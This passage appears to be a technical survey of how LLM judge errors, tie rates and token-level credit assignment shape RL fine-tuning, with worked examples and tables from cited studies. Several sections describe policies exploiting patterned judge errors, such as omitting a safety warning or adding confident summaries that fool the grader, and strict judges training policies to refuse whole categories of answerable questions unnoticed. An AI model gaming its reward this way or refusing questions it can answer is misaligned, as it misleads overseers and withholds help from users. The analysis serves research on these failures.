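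Fewer ties did not reliably predict better training either. With the smaller judge, putting the verdict first increased the share of tied pairs in all four combinations, for example from 36% to 44% for Qwen2.5-1.5B in medicine, but the trained policies still improved. In the most extreme case, when GPT-OSS-20B gave only a verdict on Qwen3-1.7B's medical responses, 69% of pairs were tied and 39% of groups were uniform, compared with 35% and 6% when it wrote a critique first. Yet the trained policies' scores on the two medical tests differed by only 0.1 and 0.2 points. Tie rates can quickly identify a judge that gives almost no signal, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two judges that both give some.

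A smaller experiment, which used a seven-billion-parameter policy and a judge model of the same kind, also gave mixed results. Ratings did better on three of four tests, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Putting the verdict before the critique also did better on three, by less than a point each, but did 3.5 points worse on RaR-Medicine.

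## What the judge's errors do to training

Judges make mistakes whatever form their scores take. Some only add noise to the gradient, and this noise averages out over enough samples. Others follow a pattern, and the policy learns the pattern along with the behaviour the developer wanted.

### Errors that average out

With the exact mean of 0.8 as its baseline, the coin-flip example has a gradient variance of 0.25 per response. Suppose the judge now adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. The mean squared advantage doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, and the variance becomes

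$$25.25 \times (0.01 + 0.01) - 0.0025 \approx 0.50.$$

The average gradient is still 0.05 because the error favours A as often as B, but the number of responses needed rises from 100 to 201. The error now accounts for half of the noise, although it hardly mattered without a baseline.

Averaging $k$ judge calls per response divides only the judge's part by $k$, so four calls bring the variance to $0.25 + 0.25/4 \approx 0.31$. Doubling the number of responses halves both parts and brings it to 0.25. That is the larger reduction, but it may also cost more. If generating a response and computing its gradient costs $g$, and one judge call costs $c$, the cost of reaching a given accuracy is proportional to

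$$(g + kc)\left(V_{\text{responses}} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{k}\right), \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad k = \sqrt{\frac{g}{c} \cdot \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{V_{\text{responses}}}}.$$

In the example the two variances are almost equal, so the best $k$ is about $\sqrt{g/c}$. One call is best if a call costs as much as a response, and four are best if it costs a sixteenth as much. Four calls are better than one whenever a call costs less than about a quarter of a response. But the judges with the most random scores are often those that reason in writing before scoring, and their calls are also the most expensive.

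Calling a reward model repeatedly does not reduce its errors if it always gives a response the same score. Its errors can still cancel across responses if they are unrelated to anything the responses have in common. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if it does not depend on the prompt or the response once we know whether the response is correct, and systematic otherwise.

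### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose instead that the judge adds 0.1 to the score whenever the second token is A. The second token has nothing to do with quality, so the true gradient for its parameter is zero. But the expected score is now $0.7 + 0.2\,\sigma(\theta_1) + 0.1\,\sigma(\theta_2)$, and its slope in $\theta_2$ is

$$0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025,$$

half the size of the true signal. More judge calls return the same bonus, and more responses only measure the false gradient more precisely. A better baseline cannot help either, because baselines leave the average gradient unchanged. Even with unlimited samples, the update points 27 degrees away from the true gradient. If ten irrelevant tokens each had such a bonus, the false part would be 0.079 units long, longer than the true part.

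In the example, training ends with a policy that always writes A in second place, which is harmless, though A could also stand for a reassuring phrase or a needless disclaimer. The judge's error is worse when it affects the token that matters, which here is the warning. If the judge gave a bonus of 0.3 to responses without the warning, they would score 1.0 while responses with it scored 0.9, and the policy would learn to leave the warning out.

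### Flipped verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict is either right or wrong, so the usual model of its errors is a coin that sometimes flips it. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-pass rate, the share of bad responses that the judge accepts, and $\rho^-$ the false-rejection rate, the share of good responses that it turns down. If $r^*$ is the correct verdict, 1 or 0, then the judge's average verdict is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*.$$

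If the judge passes 20% of bad responses and fails 10% of good ones, a bad response scores 0.2 on average and a good one 0.9. Subtracting the group mean removes the offset they share but leaves a gap of 0.7 between them, instead of the 1 that an error-free judge would give. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average gradient keeps its direction and is multiplied by exactly this factor, $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the two error rates.

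Training updates still favor good responses even when most of the judge's passes are false, as long as a good response is more likely to pass than a bad one. For example, if a judge passes 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, and 10 of 100 responses are good, it passes 9 good responses and 18 bad ones, so two thirds of its passes are false.

The errors do make the estimate noisier, and hard prompts suffer most. The table uses the same two error rates.

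| True pass rate | Passes that are false | Signal left under GRPO | Responses needed, compared with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 70% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 67% | 47% | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 96% | 17% | 34 times |

The last column assumes that noise dominates and that good and bad responses have gradients of similar length. The third column comes from the factor in *Noise-corrected GRPO* for the full algorithm, $(1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the correct verdicts and $\tilde\sigma$ is that of the judge's verdicts. On hard prompts, false passes increase $\tilde\sigma$. Because GRPO divides by $\tilde\sigma$, in large groups a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets only 1.2 times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, instead of the five times it would get with correct verdicts.

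Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call the surviving fraction $J$ and study its effect over a whole run. In their analysis, if $J$ is positive, the share of bad responses shrinks towards zero, and errors change the speed of learning but not the result. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, the bad responses take over. When they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with artificially flipped verdicts, accuracy switched from rising to falling near $J = 0$, as predicted.

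False passes did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists Rad and colleagues' scores at $J = 0.3$ as 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. One possible reason, based on the variance calculation, is that most responses to a hard prompt are bad, so the false-pass rate applies to more of them than the false-rejection rate does. Swapping the two rates in the table, to 0.1 for false passes and 0.2 for false rejections, would lower the 4.5 in the middle row to 3.2.

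*Noise-corrected GRPO*, however, proves that flipped verdicts lower the final pass rate. Its analysis includes a KL penalty, while Rad and colleagues' result holds without one. Errors shrink the reward but not the penalty, so the policy stays closer to its starting point. If training maximizes the plain reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a good response by $e^{J/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.2$ and the starting pass rate is 10%, the pass rate settles at 94% with a perfect judge and 79% with $J = 0.7$, and more training does not close that gap.

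### Simulated errors and real ones

The same number of flips can do different amounts of damage depending on how they are distributed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, with unit tests as the reward, and flipped some of the test results. When they flipped all the results in a random 10% of groups, the final score was 0.883, against 0.884 without errors. When they flipped all the results of a random 10% of individual responses, the score fell to 0.863, though that result comes from only two runs.

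If the judge flips every verdict in a group, the group's advantages change sign. When this happens to 10% of groups, 80% of the signal remains on average, and groups whose responses all passed or all failed still have no effect. Errors on individual responses can create differences within those groups. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being flipped, a group of eight responses that should all get the same verdict has at least one wrong verdict 57% of the time. GRPO gives a lone flipped response in such a group an advantage of 2.47 or −2.47.

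Plesner and colleagues found an average loss of at most one point when up to 20% of groups were flipped whole, although the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model trained on mathematics reached 72.0 with 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9 with none, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The formula for $J$ predicts only slower learning in both cases.

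All these flips are artificial. Plesner and colleagues redrew theirs each time a problem came up, so a problem that received wrong verdicts once would usually receive correct ones later. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests and 0.487 before training. We can't tell from one run per judge which of the small judge's errors lowered the score, but the drop was far larger than any they saw with moderate random flips.

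### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, there is a simple way to undo the average effect of the flips. *Noise-corrected GRPO* adapts it from supervised learning and replaces each verdict $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}.$$

If the judge passes 20% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones, the corrected score is 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a rejection. Good responses then average 1 and bad ones average 0, as they would with a perfect judge. The correction does not identify which verdicts are wrong.

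Subtracting the group mean leaves only the formula's multiplication by $1/0.7$, or 1.43. This raises signal and noise equally, so it does not reduce the number of responses needed. Egashira and colleagues observe that a similar correction by Cai and colleagues effectively changes the learning rate. GRPO cancels the multiplication when it divides by the standard deviation, so *Noise-corrected GRPO* also changes the divisor. It subtracts the variance that the flips added from the variance of the corrected rewards, then divides by the square root of the result. The experiments used five responses per prompt, so the estimate of the remaining variance is rough, and the program has to replace negative values with a small positive number.

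To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems and made half of the answers wrong by altering numbers or adding bugs to code. For the mathematics set, this gave 747 right and 747 wrong answers, enough to guarantee that the estimate of $J$ is within about 0.11 of the true value. The table shows the error rates and the accuracy of two small policies trained without GRPO's division. The first two reward models scored grade-school mathematics, and the third scored code.

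| Reward model | False-pass rate | False-rejection rate | Signal left | Qwen3-0.6B, without → with correction | Llama-3.2-1B, without → with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | 46% | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 59% | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 24% | 9.0 → 10.5 | 8.6 → 8.7 |

The correction helped in all six cases, by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. But a test with artificially flipped verdicts casts doubt on whether these gains come from undoing the judge's errors. The corrected Llama policy scored 71.0, while the same policy trained on perfect verdicts scored 65.7. A method that restores the error-free gradient should not beat error-free training by five points. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as a regularizer.

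The runs with GRPO's division also show how much results vary by chance. Rescaling the verdicts without changing how the divisor is computed should make no difference, yet one such run scored 72.8 and its uncorrected counterpart 76.5. This gap of almost four points between mathematically equivalent runs is larger than several of the gains in the table.

Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. These experiments used the AdamW optimizer, which largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, so multiplying the reward by a constant mainly weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Lowering the penalty directly might work just as well, and it requires no estimate of the judge's error rates.

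### When errors depend on the response

The correction assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is good or bad. A learning policy can violate this assumption. Suppose the judge accepts every bad response that opens with a confident summary, and 20% of the bad responses do. Calibration finds a false-pass rate of 0.2, exactly as if the errors were random. But these responses earn a reward of 1 every time, more than the 0.9 that good responses average, so training makes them more common. Once half of the bad responses open this way, the false-pass rate is 0.5 and $J$ has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4. If all of them do, $J$ is −0.1. (A policy can also come upon such errors by exploration and exploit them, which is the subject of a later section.)

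Egashira and colleagues added errors to an otherwise perfect checker while training two models on decimal arithmetic. Randomly flipped verdicts and false rejections that followed a pattern mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The false-rejection rate started near 1 but fell quickly once the Qwen policy had switched to Chinese, and the policy then learned the arithmetic.

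Patterned false passes were worse, and their initial rate did not predict how much worse. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, accuracy levelled off early. Egashira and colleagues then restricted the false passes to one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false-pass rate but made the result worse, especially for the OLMo policy. One-sided errors push the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently, because there are no errors on the other side to partly offset them.

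A judge's natural errors also depend on more than whether the response is correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that had no access to reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% to the easiest. As the model writing the responses became stronger, the share of wrong responses that the judge caught fell from 68% to 17%. A single pair of error rates, measured on answers with altered numbers before training begins, describes such a judge badly. Gupta and Joshi also survey an experiment by Zhu and Kang in which the reference answers were a model's own typical mistakes. A related correction failed there even with the true error rates.

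Averages can hide this kind of concentration. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied weak unit tests that accept some incorrect programs. As theory predicts for a positive $J$, the false passes did not multiply during training, and accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on certain tasks.

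### Which errors reach new questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked which of a judge's errors a policy carries over to questions outside its training set. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Each run used 750 questions and GRPO with a KL penalty.

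Errors about single answers mostly affected only the question where they occurred. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained more often than other judges did. The difference was 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new questions, 9% as large. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of all wrong answers. After training, it accepted more than 80% of its policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

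They placed other errors on the same scale. The right-hand column gives the effect on new questions as a share of the effect on training questions.

| Error | Share that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each question type | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| A strict judge's own rejections of right answers | 17–27% |
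| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects right answers on certain question types | 77–87% |

A judge's error carries over to new questions if it depends on something the policy can recognize in the question or in its own answer. The running example suggests that this is because arbitrary errors push the shared parameters in unrelated directions, which cancel on a new question, while a bonus for long answers pushes in the same direction every time. Correct verdicts about single answers did not carry over much either. Training with the answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training without outside knowledge.

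### Twelve verdicts

If a lenient judge accepts so many answers that answering always scores better on average than saying "I don't know", the policy learns to answer everything. To prevent this, Yue and Vance raised the score an answer needed to pass. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. One judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 0.96 probability of being correct and the threshold was 0.98.

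The judges gave lower scores to correct answers about former states than to those about present-day ones. Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about former states, and this judge rejected eleven of those answers. Before training, Llama could name 187 capitals of former states that were not in the training set. After training, it refused to name 98% of them, but only 1% of the present-day capitals it could name before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so training had not erased most of these answers.

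To show that the twelve verdicts were responsible, they copied the verdicts of a judge set to be much more lenient, so that it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and then changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. With all twelve accepted, Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about capitals of former states whose answers it knew (0%, 1% and 13% in three runs). With all twelve rejected, it refused 90% (79%, 93% and 100% in three runs). The twelve questions made up 1.6% of the training set. In a similar test with a stricter grader, rejecting only four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

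The policies also amplified their judges' biases. One strict judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

Errors spread evenly over all kinds of question can cause general refusal instead. On one of the three question sets, grading against the answer key rejected 37–39% of right answers because their wording did not match. With a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", the policy should answer when it is at least 50% likely to be right. If the grader rejects 38% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, this threshold rises to $0.5/0.62$, or 81%. Under this grading, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up saying "I don't know" to everything. The flipped-verdict model does not capture this effect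 because it assumes the same error rates for all responses, whereas here a refusal always earns its fixed reward.

How far this applies to safety training is unknown. Yue and Vance tried to set up a similar experiment with harmless and harmful requests, but trained no policy because the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster by category. Their result also covers only short answers and policies of seven or eight billion parameters. With live judges at the lenient setting, Llama still lost an average of 38% of the former-state capitals under one of the four judges and 42% under another, though single runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

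### Five judges with the same blind spot

Letting several judges vote should help if their errors are independent. Yue and Vance had five judges vote and set the judges' thresholds so that the majority accepted 35% of answers. The vote separated right answers from wrong ones better than the single judges did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. After training, Qwen refused 85% of the former-state capitals and Llama refused 95%.

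The judges came from different laboratories but had doubts about the same answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three tested alongside it rejected it too in 76–88% of cases. Voting removes errors that the judges make separately, and this was one they shared. The better accuracy of the vote might allow a looser threshold. In one such setting it rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train with it. (Ensembles as a defence against exploitation come up again later.)

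### Why accuracy and refusal rates look normal

A policy's accuracy and refusal rate, which developers normally watch, can stay almost the same while the policy stops answering a whole category of questions. Yue and Vance compared policies trained by strict judges with policies that abstained equally often but had learned from random rejections. Per 100 new questions, the policies trained by strict judges refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, and the others refused 26.6. Strict judging led to many more refusals on some kinds of question and fewer on others, without increasing the total.

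In the twelve-verdict experiment, the policies that had lost the former-state capitals abstained on fewer ordinary test questions (6%) than those that had kept them (8%), so the total refusal rate did not reveal the loss. The 750 test questions included only 11 former-state capitals that Llama knew. Refusing all of them lowers accuracy by 1.5 points and reward by only 0.7, since each refusal still gets half credit. Reward varied more than that between runs with the same grader, from 72.0 to 75.4. The loss became obvious only when Yue and Vance counted refusals separately for each kind of question.

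## Dividing credit among tokens

Even a judge that makes no mistakes doesn't show which tokens earned its score. In the coin-flip example, the variance of 0.25 that remains after subtracting the exact mean comes entirely from crediting all tokens equally. Crediting only the right token would remove this variance, but a method that picked the wrong token would lose the learning signal.

### What a single score already contains

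He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, argue that a single score loses less than many people think. Suppose that every token has a true reward $r_t$ that nobody can observe, and that the judge reports only the total, $R = \sum_t r_t$. Their Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem shows that using the total gives the same gradient, on average, as using the individual rewards.

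The proof reverses the earlier reward-to-go argument. The ideal multiplier for token $t$ is the expected reward-to-go. Adding the rewards for earlier tokens makes the multiplier the expected total reward without changing the expected gradient. The score of the sampled response is an unbiased estimate of that expected total.

He et al. conclude that developers can focus on improving the judge of the whole response. They also ask whether earlier token-level methods did better because they divided credit better or because they used extra information. A judge that checks every sentence may catch an error that a judge of the whole response misses. The theorem assumes that the reported total is right, so it doesn't cover that case.

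The theorem also concerns only the average gradient. The score of one response can be far from the expected score, and He and colleagues derive a less noisy multiplier for each token:

$$A_t = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, y_{\le t}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, y_{<t}].$$

This is the change in the expected score when the policy writes token $t$. It is only nearly optimal, because the derivation assumes that rewards are unrelated to the tokens' gradients.

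In the coin-flip example, the expected score is 0.8 before the first token. It becomes 0.9 after A or 0.7 after B, and no later token changes it. The first token therefore gets an advantage of 0.1 or −0.1, and the other hundred get zero. This removes the remaining noise, so one response is enough.

If only the second token gets credit, the estimate for the first parameter is always zero, and sampling more responses does not change that. Real methods usually fall between these extremes. Each method in the table subtracts the exact mean reward and then multiplies each token's gradient by a weight.

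| Weight on the first token | Weight on each other token | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6,400 |
| 0 | 1 | no number is enough |

Weights between 0.5 and 4 can thus remove nearly all the noise or make it 64 times worse. (The optimal token baseline carries less risk, since it lowers noise without trying to locate causes.)

### Forecasting the score partway through

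The multiplier $A_t$ requires the expected score of an unfinished response. A value model learns to predict it. Let $V_t$ be the prediction after token $t$, with the real score $R$ in place of the prediction after the last token, and let $\delta_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$. PPO normally uses *generalized advantage estimation*, which adds up these changes with fading weights:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

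With $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals $R - V_{t-1}$, the real score minus a baseline, which is correct on average even if the value model is poor. With $\lambda = 0$, only $\delta_t$ remains. This has the least noise but passes all the value model's errors into the gradient. He and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.95 as the typical range for $\lambda$.

Even values this close to 1 can remove almost all of the signal from early tokens in a long response until the value model improves. Suppose that the value model has learned nothing yet and predicts 0.8 after every token in the example. The only change then comes at token 101, when the real score arrives, and the first token's share of that change is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. This may partly explain why PPO did worse in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests the more it relied on the value model.

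A perfect value model would give the ideal credit at any $\lambda$. This is why He and colleagues expect PPO to have an advantage over GRPO and similar methods if PPO's value model is well initialized. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), found that nearly all methods for language models use the full sampled score, and that credit based on learned predictions remains little explored.

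*VinePPO* (2024) replaces the value model with sampling. A language model can resume generation from any point in a text, so the method samples several continuations of an unfinished response and averages their scores. The difference between the averages at two points is the credit for the text between them. The policy doesn't train on these continuations.

These estimates are unbiased but take a lot of compute. With four continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points in a 500-token response, the policy writes about 10,000 extra tokens, 20 times the length of the response. A learned judge then has to read 40 extra responses, whereas a program can check 40 extra answers to a sum with almost no compute. Credit is a difference between two averages, so the judge's random errors also enter twice. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two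 averages of four has an error of about 0.07, not counting sampling noise, while the true advantage in the example is only 0.1.

He et al. propose a version that needs less compute, which samples continuations at a few positions and interpolates between them. It works well if the expected score changes gradually, but a single dangerous instruction can lower the score abruptly, and interpolation then attributes part of the drop to the neighbouring sentences.

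### Splitting up the judge's score

A reward model reads from left to right and normally reports its score only at the last token, but it can just as well produce a score after every token. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* uses this to divide credit, with a method called RED. Each token's reward is the change it makes in the partial score:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

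This costs very little, because one pass through the reward model gives all the partial scores and the reward model needs no retraining. The intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up:

$$\sum_t \tilde r_t = R(x, y) - R(x, \varnothing),$$

where $R(x, \varnothing)$ is the score of the prompt with no response. It is the same for every response to that prompt, so the best response remains the best.

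RED is a case of *potential-based shaping*, a technique from 1999 that adds to each token's reward the change in some function $\Phi$ of the text so far, called the potential. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every response, these changes add up to $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, so the optimal policy stays the same for any such $\Phi$. In RED, $\Phi$ is the reward model's score for the partial response, set to zero once the response ends.

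If each token gets credit for the rewards from its own position onward, its multiplier is $R(x,y) - R(x, y_{<t})$. This is REINFORCE with the partial score as a baseline, so the gradient stays correct on average. The noise falls only if the partial scores are good forecasts of the final score, and a reward model trained on finished responses isn't trained to produce them. For example, it may give a low score to an answer about cleaners that is one sentence short of the warning.

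Dividing a score among tokens can assign credit wrongly even if the total stays the same. Tokens get no credit for earlier rewards, so a reward may come after the token that caused it but not before. For example, if a method reads the finished response and attaches the penalty for a dangerous sentence to the opening greeting, the tokens in the dangerous sentence aren't penalized. A reward model that reads from left to right cannot cause this problem, because each partial score depends only on the text so far.

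Some methods divide the score after looking at the whole response. In the BOOSTAPR experiments on program repair, Li and colleagues trained one model to score a patch and another to divide that score among its edited lines. The shares add up to 1 across the finished patch, so an early line's reward depends on later lines. Dividing the score still helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy, raising the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified from 38.3% to 40.7%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 1.2 to 3.6 points. On a set of Java bugs, the share rose from 19.2% to 24.8%, although the training data contained only Python. Both judges had learned from test results, and tests also decided whether a bug was fixed. The division increased the share fixed by 3.6 points among bugs whose error traces gave clear evidence about the faulty lines, but by only 1.1 points among those that depended on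 rougher rules.

For preference training, Chen and colleagues divide a reward model's score among sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence, within set limits. Both steps preserve the total.

### Redistribution with learned judges

All the experiments with RED used learned reward models. On general questions, GPT-4 preferred the LLaMA-7B policy to its starting model in 33.5% of cases after PPO with a single score and 59.5% after PPO with RED. With Llama 3 8B, wins rose from 38.0% to 44.5%, but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%. On summaries, RED raised LLaMA's win rate from 56.5% to 65.5% and left Llama 3's almost unchanged. On the general questions, RED also moved the LLaMA policy away from its starting model faster than ordinary PPO did, so part of the gain may come from larger updates.

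The method was also tested for safety, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm. The table gives the share of responses counted as safe under the learned harm scores.

| Policy and algorithm | Single score | Redistributed score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, PPO with a fixed weight on harm | 50.3% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA, PPO with a learned weight on harm | 67.2% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA, leave-one-out REINFORCE | 44.2% | 37.0% |
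| Llama 3, PPO with a fixed weight on harm | 58.2% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3, PPO with a learned weight on harm | 51.6% | 57.3% |

The third row is puzzling because RED should make no difference to leave-one-out REINFORCE. As Ahmadian and colleagues describe it, that method uses only a response's total reward, and the constant $R(x,\varnothing)$ cancels when the average reward of the other responses is subtracted. The seven-point fall therefore probably comes from an implementation detail or chance. The gains with PPO are more plausible, but the evidence for them is weak because they were measured with the same kind of learned score that guided training. When GPT-4 compared the policies with their starting models, RED changed the win rate by between −1 and +6.5 points.

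Dividing the score poorly can give worse results than ordinary PPO. The same experiments included a method that divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights. On the general questions, LLaMA's final reward was −0.43 with this method, compared with 1.46 with ordinary PPO.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, trained a new reward model to score short segments. A segment ends where the next token becomes hard to predict, which tends to happen between phrases. The reward model has no labels for individual segments, so it learns to make the average of a response's segment scores agree with human preferences between whole responses. Each segment's reward is then divided equally among its tokens.

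The experiments trained policies with PPO and compared reward models built for different units of text. The scores are percentage win rates judged by GPT-4o, and those for AlpacaEval are adjusted for length.

| Unit that gets a reward | Phi-3-mini, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Phi-3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9 | 25.1 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
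| Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | – | – |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 25.1 | 30.4 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 23.8 | 26.0 |

Scoring segments gave the best results in every column. With Phi-3-mini, scoring single tokens did worse on Arena-Hard than scoring whole responses. Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model that reads from left to right can't judge a token well, because a token is often only part of a word and its contribution depends on the text that follows.

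The gains depended heavily on how the segment rewards were normalized. Yin and colleagues adjusted each reward for its position in the response. Without normalization, Phi-3-mini scored 19.6 on AlpacaEval, far below the 27.1 it reached when trained on a single score per response. The reward model also learns from the average of the segment scores, while PPO maximizes their sum. Potential-based shaping does not cover this mismatch, and a policy could in principle gain by writing more segments. However, the policy trained on segment rewards wrote only slightly longer responses than the one trained on a single score.

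When an ordinary reward model scored the segments, the AlpacaEval score fell to 14.4, below the starting model's, and responses shrank to less than half their original length. This may have happened because the partial scores were added together. Each extra segment then adds another score, so negative scores favour short responses. RED also uses an ordinary reward model on unfinished text, but it takes differences between scores, so the total stays fixed.

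### Giving some tokens more weight

Other methods keep the response's advantage $A$ and multiply each token's gradient by a weight:

$$\hat g = A \sum_t w_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

These methods lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. If two tokens matter equally and one gets four times the weight of the other, the average update points 31 degrees away from the true gradient. A small bias may still be worthwhile if the weights remove enough noise.

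In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) replace a calculation in the reasoning, such as "23 + 45 = 68", with blank tokens and measure how much the probability of the model's final answer falls. The larger the fall, the more weight the calculation gets, within a range of 0.5 to 4. The method takes one extra forward pass for each masked span and lengthened training by 32% to 74%.

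The experiments tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with checkable answers, using three policies of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and three runs per setting.

| Policy | Equal weights | Weights from masking | Weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 76.4 |

The gains are small, and only the one for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant at the end of training. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy for all three policies, which is better evidence that masking picks out spans that matter. But masking measures how much an answer depends on each span, whether or not the answer is correct. Spans in wrong solutions had about the same average importance as spans in correct ones.

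Another way to find the important part is to compare two responses with the same beginning. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the policy reviews an attempt, picks the turn where it went wrong, and tries again from there with advice. Training leaves the shared turns before that point out of the gradient. If one attempt succeeds and the other fails, with advantages of 1 and −1, the shared turns' contributions to the gradient would cancel anyway. If both fail, the mistake may be in the shared turns, in which case training doesn't correct it.

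Shi and colleagues tested this on mathematics and on agent tasks such as online shopping, all of which have checkable results. Leaving out the shared turns raised the average reward of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy from 0.914 to 0.928 on household tasks and from 0.706 to 0.721 on GSM8K, but made no difference on a set of competition problems. These gains were in addition to larger ones from the retries themselves. They have not tested the method on open-ended tasks, where it is unclear whether a judge could reliably tell that a retry was better.

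The weights that take the least computation come from quantities the policy already computes, such as how improbable each token was. They show where the policy was uncertain, but they don't depend on the reward. They may also fail under LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) argues that the original model then largely determines these weights. After normalization they can become almost equal or concentrate on a few irrelevant tokens, so a study that finds no benefit from token weights under LoRA may have tested only bad weights.

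A simple way to check how evenly the weights are spread is to compute the effective share of tokens, $1/(T\sum_t w_t^2)$, with weights that add up to 1. It is 1 for equal weights and 0.01 if five tokens out of 500 share all the weight equally. Lafuente-Mercado's alternative method weights each token by how much the add-on changes the model's internal activations at that token. In a small test on mathematics problems, these weights avoided both extremes and performed competitively with the other methods.

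### Judges that point to a sentence

Process reward models score each step of a solution. Yang and colleagues say the main difficulty is labelling the steps. For PRM800K, a large dataset, people had to judge every step. Later projects estimated the labels by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does, but these labels were often worse than human ones. Yin and colleagues add that ordinary conversation may have no clear standard for judging a single step.

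A prompted judge can avoid this labelling by identifying the part of the response that its verdict concerns. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge ties each rubric item to a reasoning step, and only that step's tokens get the credit. The method compares each step's score with the scores for the same step number in other responses. This removes the need for a value model, but step three of one solution may do something different from step three of another. A step also gets no credit if no other response has a score for the same step number.

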